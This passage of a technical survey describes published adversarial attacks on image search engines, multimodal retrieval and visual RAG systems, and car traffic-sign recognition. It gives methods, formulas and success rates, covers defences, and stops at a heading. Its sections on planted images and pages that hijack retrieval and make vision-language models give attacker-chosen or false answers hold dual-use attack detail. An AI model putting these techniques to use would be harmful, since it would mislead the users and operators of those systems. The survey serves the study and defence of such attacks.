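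The 98% result is impressive but does not show that anyone can copy a commercial engine in 1,111 queries. For the Bing test, Li and colleagues used the ready-made ImageNet network as the substitute because it already worked well enough. The test pictures also came from ImageNet, so the substitute probably suited them better than it would suit a plagiarist's drawings.

Li and colleagues note that Microsoft updated Bing so often that some crafted images could stop working within a few days, although an attacker could presumably craft new ones. They also note that a "success" did not always mislead the user. When the index contained very many relevant pictures, the attack sometimes replaced all of the top results with other pictures of the same subject. They show examples but do not say how many of the roughly 980 successes were like this.

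### Rearranging products on JD and Bing

A seller may want only to move a rival's product from second place to fifth in the search results. Shoppers click far more often on items near the top, so the order affects sales. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to put a chosen set of results into a chosen order while keeping all of them on the page, in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*. In their scenario, a dishonest seller publishes a doctored product photograph on the web and shoppers use it as their query.

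They measured success by rank correlation, written τ (tau). Each pair of chosen products scores +1 if the two appear in the wanted order, and −1 if they appear in the wrong order or if either has dropped out of the visible results. τ is the average over all pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order. If the attacker picks the wanted order at random, an unmodified query scores 0 on average, because half the pairs are right by chance.

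The showpiece was a search for traditional Chinese clothing on JD SnapShop, which returns the 50 most similar products. Zhou and colleagues wanted the top five, A to E, in the order A, E, D, C, B. Before the attack only the four pairs that include A were in the right order, so τ was −0.2. After 200 queries, which took about three minutes, all ten pairs were right, with no pixel value changed by more than 1 point out of 255. The similarity scores show how little had to move:

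| Product | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.713 | 0.634 | 0.608 | 0.573 | 0.570 |
| After | 0.696 | 0.572 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.590 |

JD returned these scores with the results, but the attack deliberately ignored them, since other engines may not reveal any.

The averages are much lower. JD allowed each user 500 queries a day, so for the larger test Zhou and colleagues used only 100 per attack, with random product photographs and random target orders. With ten products, the average τ over 200 attacks on JD was 0.187, or 59% of pairs in the wanted order. With 25 products it was 0.039, or 52%, barely better than chance. On Bing, the average τ was 0.452 for five products (73% of pairs), 0.152 for ten and almost zero for 25. Individual attacks on Bing with five products varied widely, with τ ranging from −0.4 to 1 (every pair in the wanted order).

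A stronger perturbation helps most attacks, but it can hurt one that tries to reorder search results, because the targeted products may drop out of view. When Zhou and colleagues allowed changes of 4 points on JD, usually only one to three of the five products stayed in the visible results, and at 16 points almost all of them vanished. Changes of 1 or 2 points worked best. A laboratory test with full knowledge of the model and changes of up to 4 points shows the same conflict between controlling the products' order and keeping them visible. An attack that optimized only the order of five products reached a τ of 0.93, but pushed them down to an average rank of 974. When the attack also had to keep the products near the top, their average rank was about 5 and τ fell to 0.45.

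The 1-point changes that reordered JD's results had little effect on Bing's, so the tests on Bing used 8-point changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Bing may prepare uploaded images differently. The attack also failed on JD when many products had exactly the same similarity score. In a search for a machine-learning textbook, the results from 22nd to 50th place were tied, and no change to the query could put them in a particular order. The dishonest seller's photograph may also stop working if JD updates its catalogue or ranking before a shopper uses it.

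### Hiding the query from the engine

Ordinary users may also alter a query to protect their privacy. To check whether a private photograph has appeared online, a user has to upload it to a search engine, and Google stated on its help page in 2019 that it might store such uploads for seven days. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) looked for a way to search for a picture without revealing it. In their example, the user submits an altered photograph of a flower and gets the results for a tower.

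Their method begins with the flower, which they call the carrier, and changes it until its embedding matches that of the hidden target. With c for the carrier, t for the target and s for the similarity of two embeddings, it looks for the image x that does the following:

minimise 1 − s(x, t) + λ‖x − c‖²

The second term is meant to keep x looking like the carrier, but it was largely unnecessary. Even with λ set to zero, the search usually stopped at an image that still looked like the flower, because it started from the flower image and found a match nearby.

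When Tolias and colleagues knew the engine's network, the disguised queries worked almost as well as the real ones. On a collection of Paris photographs, a simple network scored a mean average precision of 41.3 with both the real and the disguised queries. Disguised queries that matched broader statistics of the network's output lost less than one point with any of five methods for condensing that output into an embedding.

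Image size caused more trouble, because engines shrink uploads, which may destroy the fine pattern that disguises the image. In one test at a size the method did not account for, the score fell from 49.7 to 29.0. Blurring the image slightly during the calculation raised that score to 37.8.

Disguised queries crafted on two networks failed on a third, scoring 6.6 where the real queries scored 54.0. Tolias and colleagues did not test a live engine, but this result suggests that their 2019 method would not have worked on one whose network was secret. The method also gives only partial privacy. The researchers could reconstruct the hidden target from images made with one version of the method, though not from those made with the others. An engine that returns photographs of a tower also has a record of what the user was looking for, whatever the query looked like.

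### Newer tests on Google and shopping engines

Transfer to unknown networks has since become easier, largely because of CLIP, a public model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned pictures to give images and matching text nearby embeddings. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes UnivIntruder, an attack that uses CLIP as its only surrogate. The attacker names a target in words, such as "hen," and the program searches for one perturbation that moves the embeddings of many pictures towards that word and away from others.

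At each step the program also rotates, shifts and rescales the pictures and covers parts of them at random, much as makers of printed patches simulate different views. Without these changes, the success rate on four families of ImageNet classifiers fell from 63–85% to at most 12%.

Xu and colleagues added the "hen" perturbation to 100 ImageNet pictures, changing pixel values by up to 16 points, and uploaded them by hand to four search services without sending any queries beforehand. Under their looser definition, the attack succeeded if a search returned hens, objects that resembled hens (such as a plate with a hen pattern) or other birds. The success rates were 53% on Google, 68% on Taobao, 79% on JD and 84% on Baidu. When only hens counted, all four rates were still above 40%. Four earlier transfer attacks with the same limit on pixel changes reached 6–12% on Google and no more than 23%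 on any of the services.

The looser rates are probably a little too high, because ImageNet contains many birds and some of the 100 pictures may have returned birds without any perturbation. Xu and colleagues do not say how many would have. Still, the earlier attacks had the same advantage and did far worse. Google's service drew a box around an object and showed matches for it, which suggests the test ran on Lens or something close to it. If so, this is the best available evidence on the current product, though it comes from a single sample of 100 pictures.

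*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also uses several public CLIP models together. It reports that a screenshot of any crafted image in the paper is enough to manipulate reverse image search. A screenshot resamples the image and may compress it, so the perturbations must be fairly robust.

The figures from the live tests measure different things:

| Attack and engine | Published | Queries needed per image | What the figure counts | Result |
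|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation, Google Images | 2018 | none | original results missing from the new list | 63% |
| QAIR, Bing | 2021 | 33 on average | images with none of the first 100 results left | 98% |
| Order attack, JD | 2021 | up to 100 | pairs in the wanted order, ten products (chance: 50%) | 59% |
| Order attack, Bing | 2021 | up to 100 | pairs in the wanted order, five products (chance: 50%) | 73% |
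| UnivIntruder, Google | 2025 | none | searches that returned hens, hen-like objects or other birds | 53% |

### Defences

The easiest defence is to limit queries, but the limit would have to be very strict. JD's limit of 500 a day would have allowed the 200-query demonstration to be run twice, or about 15 images to be attacked at the rate QAIR needed on Bing. Query limits don't stop UnivIntruder, which needs no queries.

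An operator can also try to break up the perturbation by resizing each query before computing its embedding. This works against an attacker who has not prepared for it. Li and colleagues found that a universal perturbation trained at a single image size had a dropping rate of only 17% on one model. Randomly varying the size during training raised the rate to 57%.

Xu and colleagues tried to detect their own deceptive images by testing whether slight changes, such as blur or compression, shifted their embeddings more than those of ordinary images. They found no usable difference under any of six kinds of change, probably because they had trained the perturbation to withstand such changes.

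Methods that clean up an image or adjust the network when a query arrives worked better, but they also damaged ordinary recognition. On ImageNet classifiers, the most effective method cut the attack's success rate from 71% to 0.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on untouched pictures from 70% to 32%. A less damaging method, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 19% and accuracy on untouched pictures from 71% to 65%. Nobody has shown how these methods would affect the quality of a search engine's results.

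Another option is to train the embedding network itself on deceptive inputs. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tried this for retrieval from a collection of everyday photographs. The attack moved each query's embedding as far as possible from its original position. A version of CLIP trained this way still returned pictures of the right kind, while two other models that score image similarity did not. On unaltered queries, its results looked about as good as those of one of the other two models.

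That comparison is based on example searches, with pixel changes of up to 4 points. UnivIntruder used 16 and QAIR about 25 on Bing, so it is unclear how well the hardened model would resist them. An operator who adopted it would also have to recompute the embedding of every picture in the collection, because embeddings from different networks are not comparable.

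## Images planted in the collection that a search engine searches

The attacks on visual search described so far altered the query. An attacker can instead add a crafted image to the collection, so that the engine returns it to people who searched for something else. Anyone who can list a product in an online shop, post a picture on a social network or add a file to a company's shared folder can plant such an image.

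### How one image can match thousands of queries

Models such as CLIP place images and text in one embedding space, so people can also search a collection of pictures with words. In such a space, a few points, called hubs, lie close to far more queries than their content justifies.

Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the queries. If three queries have embeddings at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between any two is 0, but a point midway between all three has a similarity of 0.58 with each. For any set of embeddings of length 1, the average similarity to the centre is the square root of the average similarity between pairs (counting each embedding paired with itself), so it is the larger of the two when the average between pairs is between 0 and 1.

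Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured this in ImageBind, a public model that embeds text, images and sound together. Two random captions had an average similarity of 0.22, while a caption and the centre of the captions had 0.45. A photograph and its own caption averaged only 0.31. An image placed at the centre would therefore beat the correct photograph for a typical caption. Ordinary photographs do not lie there (a random image and a random caption had a similarity of about 0.01), so the attacker has to move one. With x for the starting image, E for the embedding and c for the centre of a sample of queries, the attacker solves:

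maximise cos(E(x + δ), c), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Zhang and colleagues used 100 captions to find c and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 points on the 255-point scale. Their crafted images reached an average similarity of 0.39 with the captions. In a collection of 5,000 everyday photographs, a single planted image came first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub came first for 102.

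The harm depends on how many results the user looks at. The attack reduced the share of captions for which the correct photograph came first from 48% to 11%, but the share for which it was among the first ten only fell from 81% to 80%. Someone who looks at ten results therefore sees one spam image among them, while a program that reads only the first result gets the attacker's image most of the time.

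Getting a planted image to rank first is harder for image queries than for text queries because models represent images as closer to one another than to text. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the planted image came first for only 4–20% of image queries, depending on the model, although it was among the first ten for 67–91%.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a way to add an item to the collection, a sample of likely queries, and knowledge of the embedding model. The queries are easy to find. Using more than 100 captions improved the attack little, and when the captions came from a collection of videos, the planted image still ranked first for 36% of the photograph captions. With text from a collection of sound clips, the figure was 11%, and with text about birds, 5%.

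An attacker's success depends heavily on knowledge of the target model. Zhang and colleagues tested four models, targeting each in turn with images crafted on the other three. The planted image came first for 76–77% of captions when the target was ImageBind or one version of CLIP, and for 0.1–0.2% with the other two models. ImageBind and that version of CLIP share their core image network, so in the successful tests the attacker already had most of the target model. Zhang and colleagues reply that most real systems use one of a few public models, and an attacker can often guess which. That is plausible, but the 76–77% rate then applies to attackers who guess well. When an attacker instead sent the target 100,000 queries, the planted image came first for only 1–5% of captions.

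### One planted page in a document system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection and passes what it finds to a language model, which uses it to answer the user's question. Some RAG systems store each PDF page as a picture, to preserve charts and tables, and pass the picture to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) tested whether one planted page could take over such a system.

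The page has to rank high enough for the system to retrieve it, and then it has to steer the answer. Shereen and colleagues pursued both goals with one formula:

minimise 2R + G

R falls as the page's embedding moves closer to the embeddings of the target questions. G falls as the answering model becomes more likely to produce the attacker's text. No pixel value could change by more than about 8 points.

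In a targeted attack, the page is meant to come up for one or a few questions and no others. This suits someone who wants to spread a false claim about one subject. In a universal attack, the page is meant to come up for every question and make the system useless. The universal page in this study was meant to make the model answer every question with "I will not reply to you!"

The main test used 1,000 pages and 100 questions about artificial intelligence. For the universal attack, the researchers used 80 of the questions to craft pages from five different starting pages, then tested them on the other 20 questions. The attacker knew both the retriever (the model that ranks the pages) and the answering model. The ranges cover three answering models.

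| Retriever | Correct page first, no attack | Universal attack: planted page first | Universal attack: planted page in first five | Attack on one question: planted page first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 21% | 90–98% | 99–100% | 5 of 5 attempts |
| ColPali | 67% | 0% | 5–6% | 2–3 of 5 attempts |
| GME | 58% | 0% | 13–19% | 3–4 of 5 attempts |

Shereen and colleagues write that CLIP-L always retrieved the planted page first, which slightly overstates their figures. On a second collection, of reports from restaurant companies, the page came first for 71–73% of questions. CLIP-L is also an easy target. It is a large version of CLIP, not trained to find documents, and it ranked the correct page first for only one question in five. The researchers included it because it is widely used, but someone building a document system would have good reason to choose another retriever.

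Retrieval was the main obstacle for the universal attack. When the researchers gave the planted page directly to the answering model, the model usually returned the attacker's reply almost word for word, even for pages crafted against ColPali or GME.

In universal attacks without knowledge of the target models, pages crafted on other models never reached the top five results. Even when the attacker's surrogate models included the target models, the page ranked first for only 7% of questions under CLIP-L and for none under ColPali or GME.

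Targeted perturbations did not transfer either, but a cruder method partly worked. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google image generator, for a picture that the system would retrieve for one particular question. The pictures contained readable text on the subject and ranked first in all five attempts under CLIP-L and GME, and in three of five under ColPali. They were less effective at producing the attacker's answer. Pictures from OpenAI's GPT-5 did this better but ranked first in only one or two of five attempts.

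### Why the newer retrievers resisted

Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to where each model places questions and pages. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, CLIP-L's questions and pages formed separate clusters, so a page moved into the question cluster is close to all the questions. ColPali and GME mixed questions and pages, so no single spot was near every question.

ColPali's scoring rule, MaxSim, also helps. ColPali computes a separate embedding for each small piece of the question and of the page. For each piece q of the question, MaxSim finds the most similar piece p of the page, and it adds up these best matches:

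score = sum over all q of (the largest q · p over all p)

A universal page would need a good match for every piece of every question. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the largest value with the average, the planted page came first for 25% of questions instead of none. When they averaged the question's embeddings and the page's embeddings separately before comparing them, it came first for 5%. Using the largest value therefore explains part of the resistance to universal pages.

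The attack was also limited to 250 steps and small pixel changes, and the same changes had to steer the answer. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, aimed only for a high rank and allowed changes that a reader could notice. They also had full access to the retriever. On queries the attacker had not seen, a single planted screenshot reached the first ten results 26% of the time with ColPali and 42% with DSE, a similar retriever.

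The two studies are not directly comparable, because it is easier to reach the top ten results than the top five. But Zhuang and colleagues used about 1.2 million pages, over a thousand times as many as Shereen and colleagues, which should have made it harder to rank highly. ColPali looks harder to attack than CLIP-L, but its near-perfect score against the universal page is probably partly due to the weakness of the attack, and the targeted attacks in the same study show that it can be fooled.

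### Doctored pictures that need no knowledge of the model

An attacker can plant a natural-looking picture that shows something false, instead of relying on faint pixel patterns as the failed black-box attacks did. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took genuine photographs that answer a question, such as how many toes a rooster has, and used an image-editing model to change the detail that the answer depends on. The rest of each picture stayed much the same, so a search for the subject still found it.

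The researchers planted these pictures in collections of 30,000 images. Retrievers that embed text and images together ranked the doctored picture first for 67–88% of the questions. For 46–64%, it ranked first and the answering model also gave the false answer. The answering models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a model could answer correctly without any picture, adding the doctored one still led it to the false answer 62% of the time on average.

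These rates exclude the 27% of edits that failed a check before planting. The rest of each collection consisted of everyday photographs, so a doctored picture of a particular bird or building probably competed with few genuine pictures of the same subject. A web search engine might hold hundreds. Each doctored picture also works for only one question, far fewer than the thousands a hub can match.

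### One planted item per cluster

An attacker who wants to affect many searches can divide the collection into clusters of similar items and plant something at the centre of each. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this with planting everything at one overall centre in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. They wrote crafted embeddings directly into text databases, with no image or document behind them. When these embeddings made up about 1% of the database, they appeared in roughly 30% of top-ten results if planted at the single centre and 80% if planted at the cluster centres.

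Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a similar attack on real medical images. In their set-up, the system takes a user's scan, finds similar scans with their written reports, and passes these to a vision-language model, which answers a question or writes a new report. Chest X-rays look so alike that any query has many close neighbours, and one planted image can't outrank them all. The researchers therefore sorted a sample of the collection into 40 clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the embeddings of the 50 images nearest its centre and perturbed an image so that its embedding would match that average. They also subtly altered the accompanying report, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic."

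The attacker in this study needs a sample of the collection but no user queries. The 40 planted images made up less than 1% of the collection. On one set of chest X-rays searched with CLIP, a planted image came first for 33% of queries and was among the first five for 76%. In one example from the study, perturbing a single image raised the share of queries for which it ranked in the top five from 0.01% to 5%, so the attack's wide reach came from planting many images.

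The effect on the medical answers was smaller, with performance falling by an average of 8.78% across all models and tasks. The system in that test passed only the first result to the models, and for most queries that result was still genuine. The models could also draw on their own medical knowledge. Seven simple filters did little to stop the attack. The best, which removed items whose image and text did not match, cut the top-five rate from 76% to 58%. Yang and colleagues report similar retrieval results without access to the model's parameters, but the attacker must still measure how each small change to an image changes its embedding, which many search products do not reveal.

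### How close the tests came to a product

In all of these studies, the researchers built or ran the search system themselves. Only Zhang and colleagues tested something close to a commercial product, an example image-search application from Pinecone, which sells databases for embeddings. The application runs on a variant of CLIP that they did not have, so they crafted their images using a public version. A planted image came first for 7.5% of image queries and was among the first five for 32%, compared with about 2.5% for an item picked at random.

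The attack evidently also worked on a model the researchers could not inspect, though that model was probably closely related to the one they used. But the collection contained only the 200 bird photographs, so the result is weak evidence about how the attack would work on a shop or web engine with millions of pictures. None of these studies planted an image in a search service that the public uses.

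Planted text has already worked against products. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases from security companies. Zenity Labs misled Microsoft 365 Copilot with one crafted document, and Noma Security used one shared Google document to make Gemini's search leak private emails. These attacks relied on false statements or hidden instructions in words, so they show that planting content in a searched collection can work, but not that a crafted image would.

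### Scanning a collection for hubs

A hub comes up for too many queries, so an operator can look for hubs by counting how often each item appears. One defence compares each item with a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of items that match too many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that this defence cut the share of captions for which a universal hub came first from 85% to zero. It hardly affected hubs aimed at a cluster of related captions, which still came first for 95% of the captions in their cluster. The operator also has to redo the calculation whenever the collection changes, or new items go unchecked.

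Habler and colleagues, mostly at the technology company Cisco, built a scanner that flags suspicious items for a person to review. It runs 10,000 sample queries and scores each item by how often it appears among the 20 nearest results, with higher ranks counting more. It then compares each score with the median, because a few very high scores would distort an average. Further checks look for items that match many unrelated topics, keep appearing when the queries change slightly, or have near-copies elsewhere in the collection.

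In each of two tests, the researchers planted 10 hubs among about 5,000 images. The 10 images ranked most suspicious included 9 of the hubs, and the top 20 included all 10. A reviewer would have looked at 10 ordinary images to catch every hub, which is little extra work for a collection this size.

Hubs aimed at one topic are harder to find. When Habler and colleagues planted 10 of them alongside 15 harmless hubs that matched all kinds of queries, none of the 10 appeared on the review list. A scan limited to the right topic found all 10, but an operator would have to scan every topic or know which one to suspect. The researchers did not test attackers who know how the scanner works.

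The planted hubs were also embeddings optimised directly, not computed from actual images. Pixel limits keep a real image from reaching the ideal point. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reached 0.39, while the centre itself scored 0.45. Real hubs may therefore stand out less than the ones in these tests.

Habler and colleagues tested the scanner at scale by running it on a million clean text passages from the web. Only one passage in a thousand scored above 5, while planted hubs had scored 13–17. But those hubs were planted in much smaller collections, so the gap might differ if someone planted hubs among the million passages. Reviewing even 0.1% of a million passages means checking 1,000 of them. The scanner would also probably miss the doctored pictures that Liang and colleagues made, because a picture that answers one question need not appear in search results more often than an unaltered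 one.

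## Traffic sign recognition in cars on sale

Many new cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen. A detector looks for signs in each video frame, and the car shows the driver the current speed limit or a STOP symbol. Some cars also react to the signs automatically. Attacks on these systems usually use physical objects, such as a sticker on a sign or a poster beside the road.

For years, researchers tested such stickers and posters mostly on detectors running on their own computers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of the published attacks on four car models sold in the US. They presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. Most of the attacks failed, and while looking for the reason, the team found a feature of the cars that changes how many earlier results should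 be interpreted.

### Three published ways to hide a sign

The first deceptive STOP signs fooled classifiers given pictures already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), such signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) overcame this by extending Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an attack on classifiers. The researchers' program repeatedly moved and rotated the sign within the scene and changed the stickers to lower the highest STOP-sign score in any box. Outdoors, two stickers on a real sign hid it from YOLOv2 in 146 of 230 video frames. The researchers cautioned that they had tested only the detector, and that a real car would generally base its decisions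 on most of its predictions, not on a few frames.

The second attack, SIB, takes its name from *Seeing isn't Believing* by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018). It disturbs the calculations inside the network as well as the final scores, and simulates the sign in realistic road scenes. Zhao and colleagues tested it at distances of up to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. The attack became less effective as the camera approached, with the detector missing the sign in 89% of frames at 20–25 metres and 70% at 10–15 metres.

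The third, FTE, comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), who added blur and low resolution to the simulated views to imitate a car's camera. They also drove an unnamed 2021 car past a crafted 40 km/h sign. The car normally displayed the speed limit just after passing a sign, but it did not do so for the crafted sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported successful attacks on a commercial system in a car.

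Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only hiding attacks with stickers or posters that had transferred between detectors in physical tests. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the teams. Their percentages, given below, are shares of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Attack | Detector and sign in the original paper | Original success | Success when rebuilt | Original transfer to other detectors |
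|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2, STOP | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% |
| SIB | YOLOv3, STOP | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% |
| FTE | YOLOv5, 40 km/h | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% |

### Thirty tests on a rooftop car park

The team crafted each of the three attacks for a STOP sign and a 25 mph sign, once with YOLOv5 as the surrogate model and once with Faster R-CNN, which gave 12 attack signs. Two of the four cars recognise STOP signs and three recognise speed limits (Car 2 does both), so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, and the team ran each one three times. They did not know how the cars' detectors worked, so every test was a transfer attack.

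The four cars travelled at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit, on sunny afternoons with no other people or vehicles around. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect an ordinary sign. The attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. That meant before the car passed a STOP sign, or as it passed a speed limit sign, because these cars display a new limit only when they are about halfway past the sign. All four cars showed the ordinary signs every time.

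| Attack and surrogate | Car 1, STOP | Car 2, STOP | Cars 2, 3 and 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and always worked in the other two, where it hid the STOP sign from Car 2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

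The 51.6% and 6.67% figures are only loosely comparable, because the first counts video frames and the second counts whole drives past a sign. A sticker that hides a sign in half the frames may never keep the sign off the dashboard. But the results on the cars also do not follow the published ranking. FTE had by far the highest transfer rate and a reported success on a real car, yet it failed on all four cars, while RP2 had the lowest transfer rate and worked on Car 2.

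Wang and colleagues could not establish why Car 2 was so easy to fool, or why only its STOP sign detection failed. They suggest its maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, used an older model, or set different standards for different signs.

Three runs are too few to draw a conclusion about any single combination, because an attack that works half the time will still fail all three runs one time in eight. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger. If each of the 84 failed runs had had even a 5% chance of success, all of them would have failed only about 1% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent, although the three runs of a combination used the same printed sign in similar light.

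### How the cars remember a sign

Wang and colleagues then examined what the cars do after detecting a sign. They parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Car 2 kept the STOP symbol on its display until it had passed the empty spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed the speed limit when they passed where the sign had stood. This happened in every run, even when the car had detected the sign for only one second and the researchers had then waited a minute. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds.

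Wang and colleagues use the term spatial memorisation for a design in which the car stores a sign's type and position and deletes them only after passing that position, however long that takes. The design is sensible for drivers because a lorry may block a STOP sign from view after the camera has detected it.

Memory could also simply explain why the attacks failed. If the detector recognises the sign for even a second during the approach, the car stores it, and hiding the sign in every remaining frame has no effect.

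The road tests do not prove this explanation, however. Car 1 was the only car that did not remember the STOP sign after 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed. Car 2 did remember signs, and it was the only car the attacks fooled. Something else must have made the stickers fail on Car 1, at least, and the simplest possibility is that they did not transfer to its detector. Nobody outside the manufacturers can check this without the detector's output for each frame.

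### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

If a car uses spatial memorisation, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign, whereas an appearing attack, which fakes a sign, has to succeed only once.

Suppose that a car has ten chances to detect a sign and that an attack works 90% of the time at each, independently of the others. A hiding attack must work all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack fails only if it fails all ten times, which has a probability of one in ten billion. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance would still succeed in about 65% of approaches.

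Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures of system-level success. Let d be the distance from which the detector normally recognises the sign, v the speed of the car, and t the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. The car covers a distance of v × t in that time, so it has d/(vt) chances to store the sign on its approach. Researchers usually divide the approach into n stretches, such as 0–5 metres and 5–10 metres, and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each stretch. With f₁ to fₙ for these shares, the measures are:

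SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(d/(nvt))

SysHA measures hiding attacks and SysAA measures appearing attacks. The exponent is the number of chances in each stretch. An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50%, but it scores 0% on SysHA if it is a hiding attack and 100% on SysAA if it is an appearing attack.

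To test how this affects earlier claims, the team printed the three hiding attacks for a STOP sign and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres. They ran each attack's videos through the detector it was made for (white-box) and six other detectors (transfer). They averaged the system-level scores over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | White-box, share of frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, share of frames | Transfer, SysHA |
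|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Poor performance over one range of distances is enough to make an attack fail. RP2 hid the sign from the model it targeted in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5–10 metres. Memory explains only part of the fall in FTE's score. FTE hid a speed limit sign in 98.8% of frames in the original paper, but hid a STOP sign in fewer than half of frames in this test.

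The size of the fall depends heavily on t, which is known only to be at most one second, the shortest time the team displayed a sign. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if the car needs a full second and 2% if it needs half a second. At 35 mph and one second, the attacker's best case in this range, it gives about 20%, still far below the 56.8% of frames.

The formulas also assume that the chance of success at each moment is independent of the others, although neighbouring video frames are very similar. If success at one moment makes success at the next more likely, a hiding attack will do better than its SysHA score suggests, and an appearing attack will do worse than its SysAA score suggests. The scores are useful for comparing attacks, but they do not predict how often a given car will miss a sign.

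The new measures also reverse the ranking of Zhao and colleagues' two attacks. Against its target detector, their hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as their appearing attack, but at system level the hiding attack scored 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%. With transfer to other detectors, the scores were 12.4% and 64.2%, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues also designed a nested poster for appearing attacks, with a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, the share of frames in which the attack succeeded rose from under 70% to over 80%. The system-level score rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster already worked at least once on almost every approach.

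A defence against hiding attacks only has to make the sign detectable for long enough that the car stores it, but a defence against appearing attacks has to work throughout the car's approach.

Mislabelling attacks are harder to judge because Wang and colleagues did not test whether the cars keep the first sign they store or replace it with a later detection. If a car keeps the first sign, the attack has to work at a distance, where the camera captures the least detail. If a later detection replaces it, the last moments before the sign matter most, at least for speed limits.

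### Limits of the road tests

The low speed probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. A car that detects a sign from 30 metres away takes about 13 seconds to reach it at 5 mph, but just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, the formula for hiding gives a success rate of 24% at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. Motion blur at higher speed could shift the result either way, so the 6.67% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary roads.

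The road tests covered only transfer attacks. An attacker who had extracted the detector from one of these cars could craft a sticker for it directly, and would probably do better. Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the cars, which their own analysis suggests are more dangerous. They judged success by what the dashboard displayed, so the results do not show whether any car would have braked.

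Manufacturers could combine map data with camera detections, and a map might then reveal a hidden sign. Map data can't explain the failures on the rooftop, because no map contained the temporary signs there. For 12 of the 13 leading brands that offer sign recognition, the team found no evidence that the system uses anything but the camera.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands. But they tested one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models, so the true share could be lower.

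To protect the manufacturers, Wang and colleagues list five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, without saying which four they tested. They told the makers of all four cars about the results and agreed with them on this degree of anonymity. They do not report whether any maker changed its software. The secrecy is reasonable, but drivers of the five models cannot tell whether their own car is Car 2, and other researchers cannot easily check the result.

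### Posters that cars read as signs

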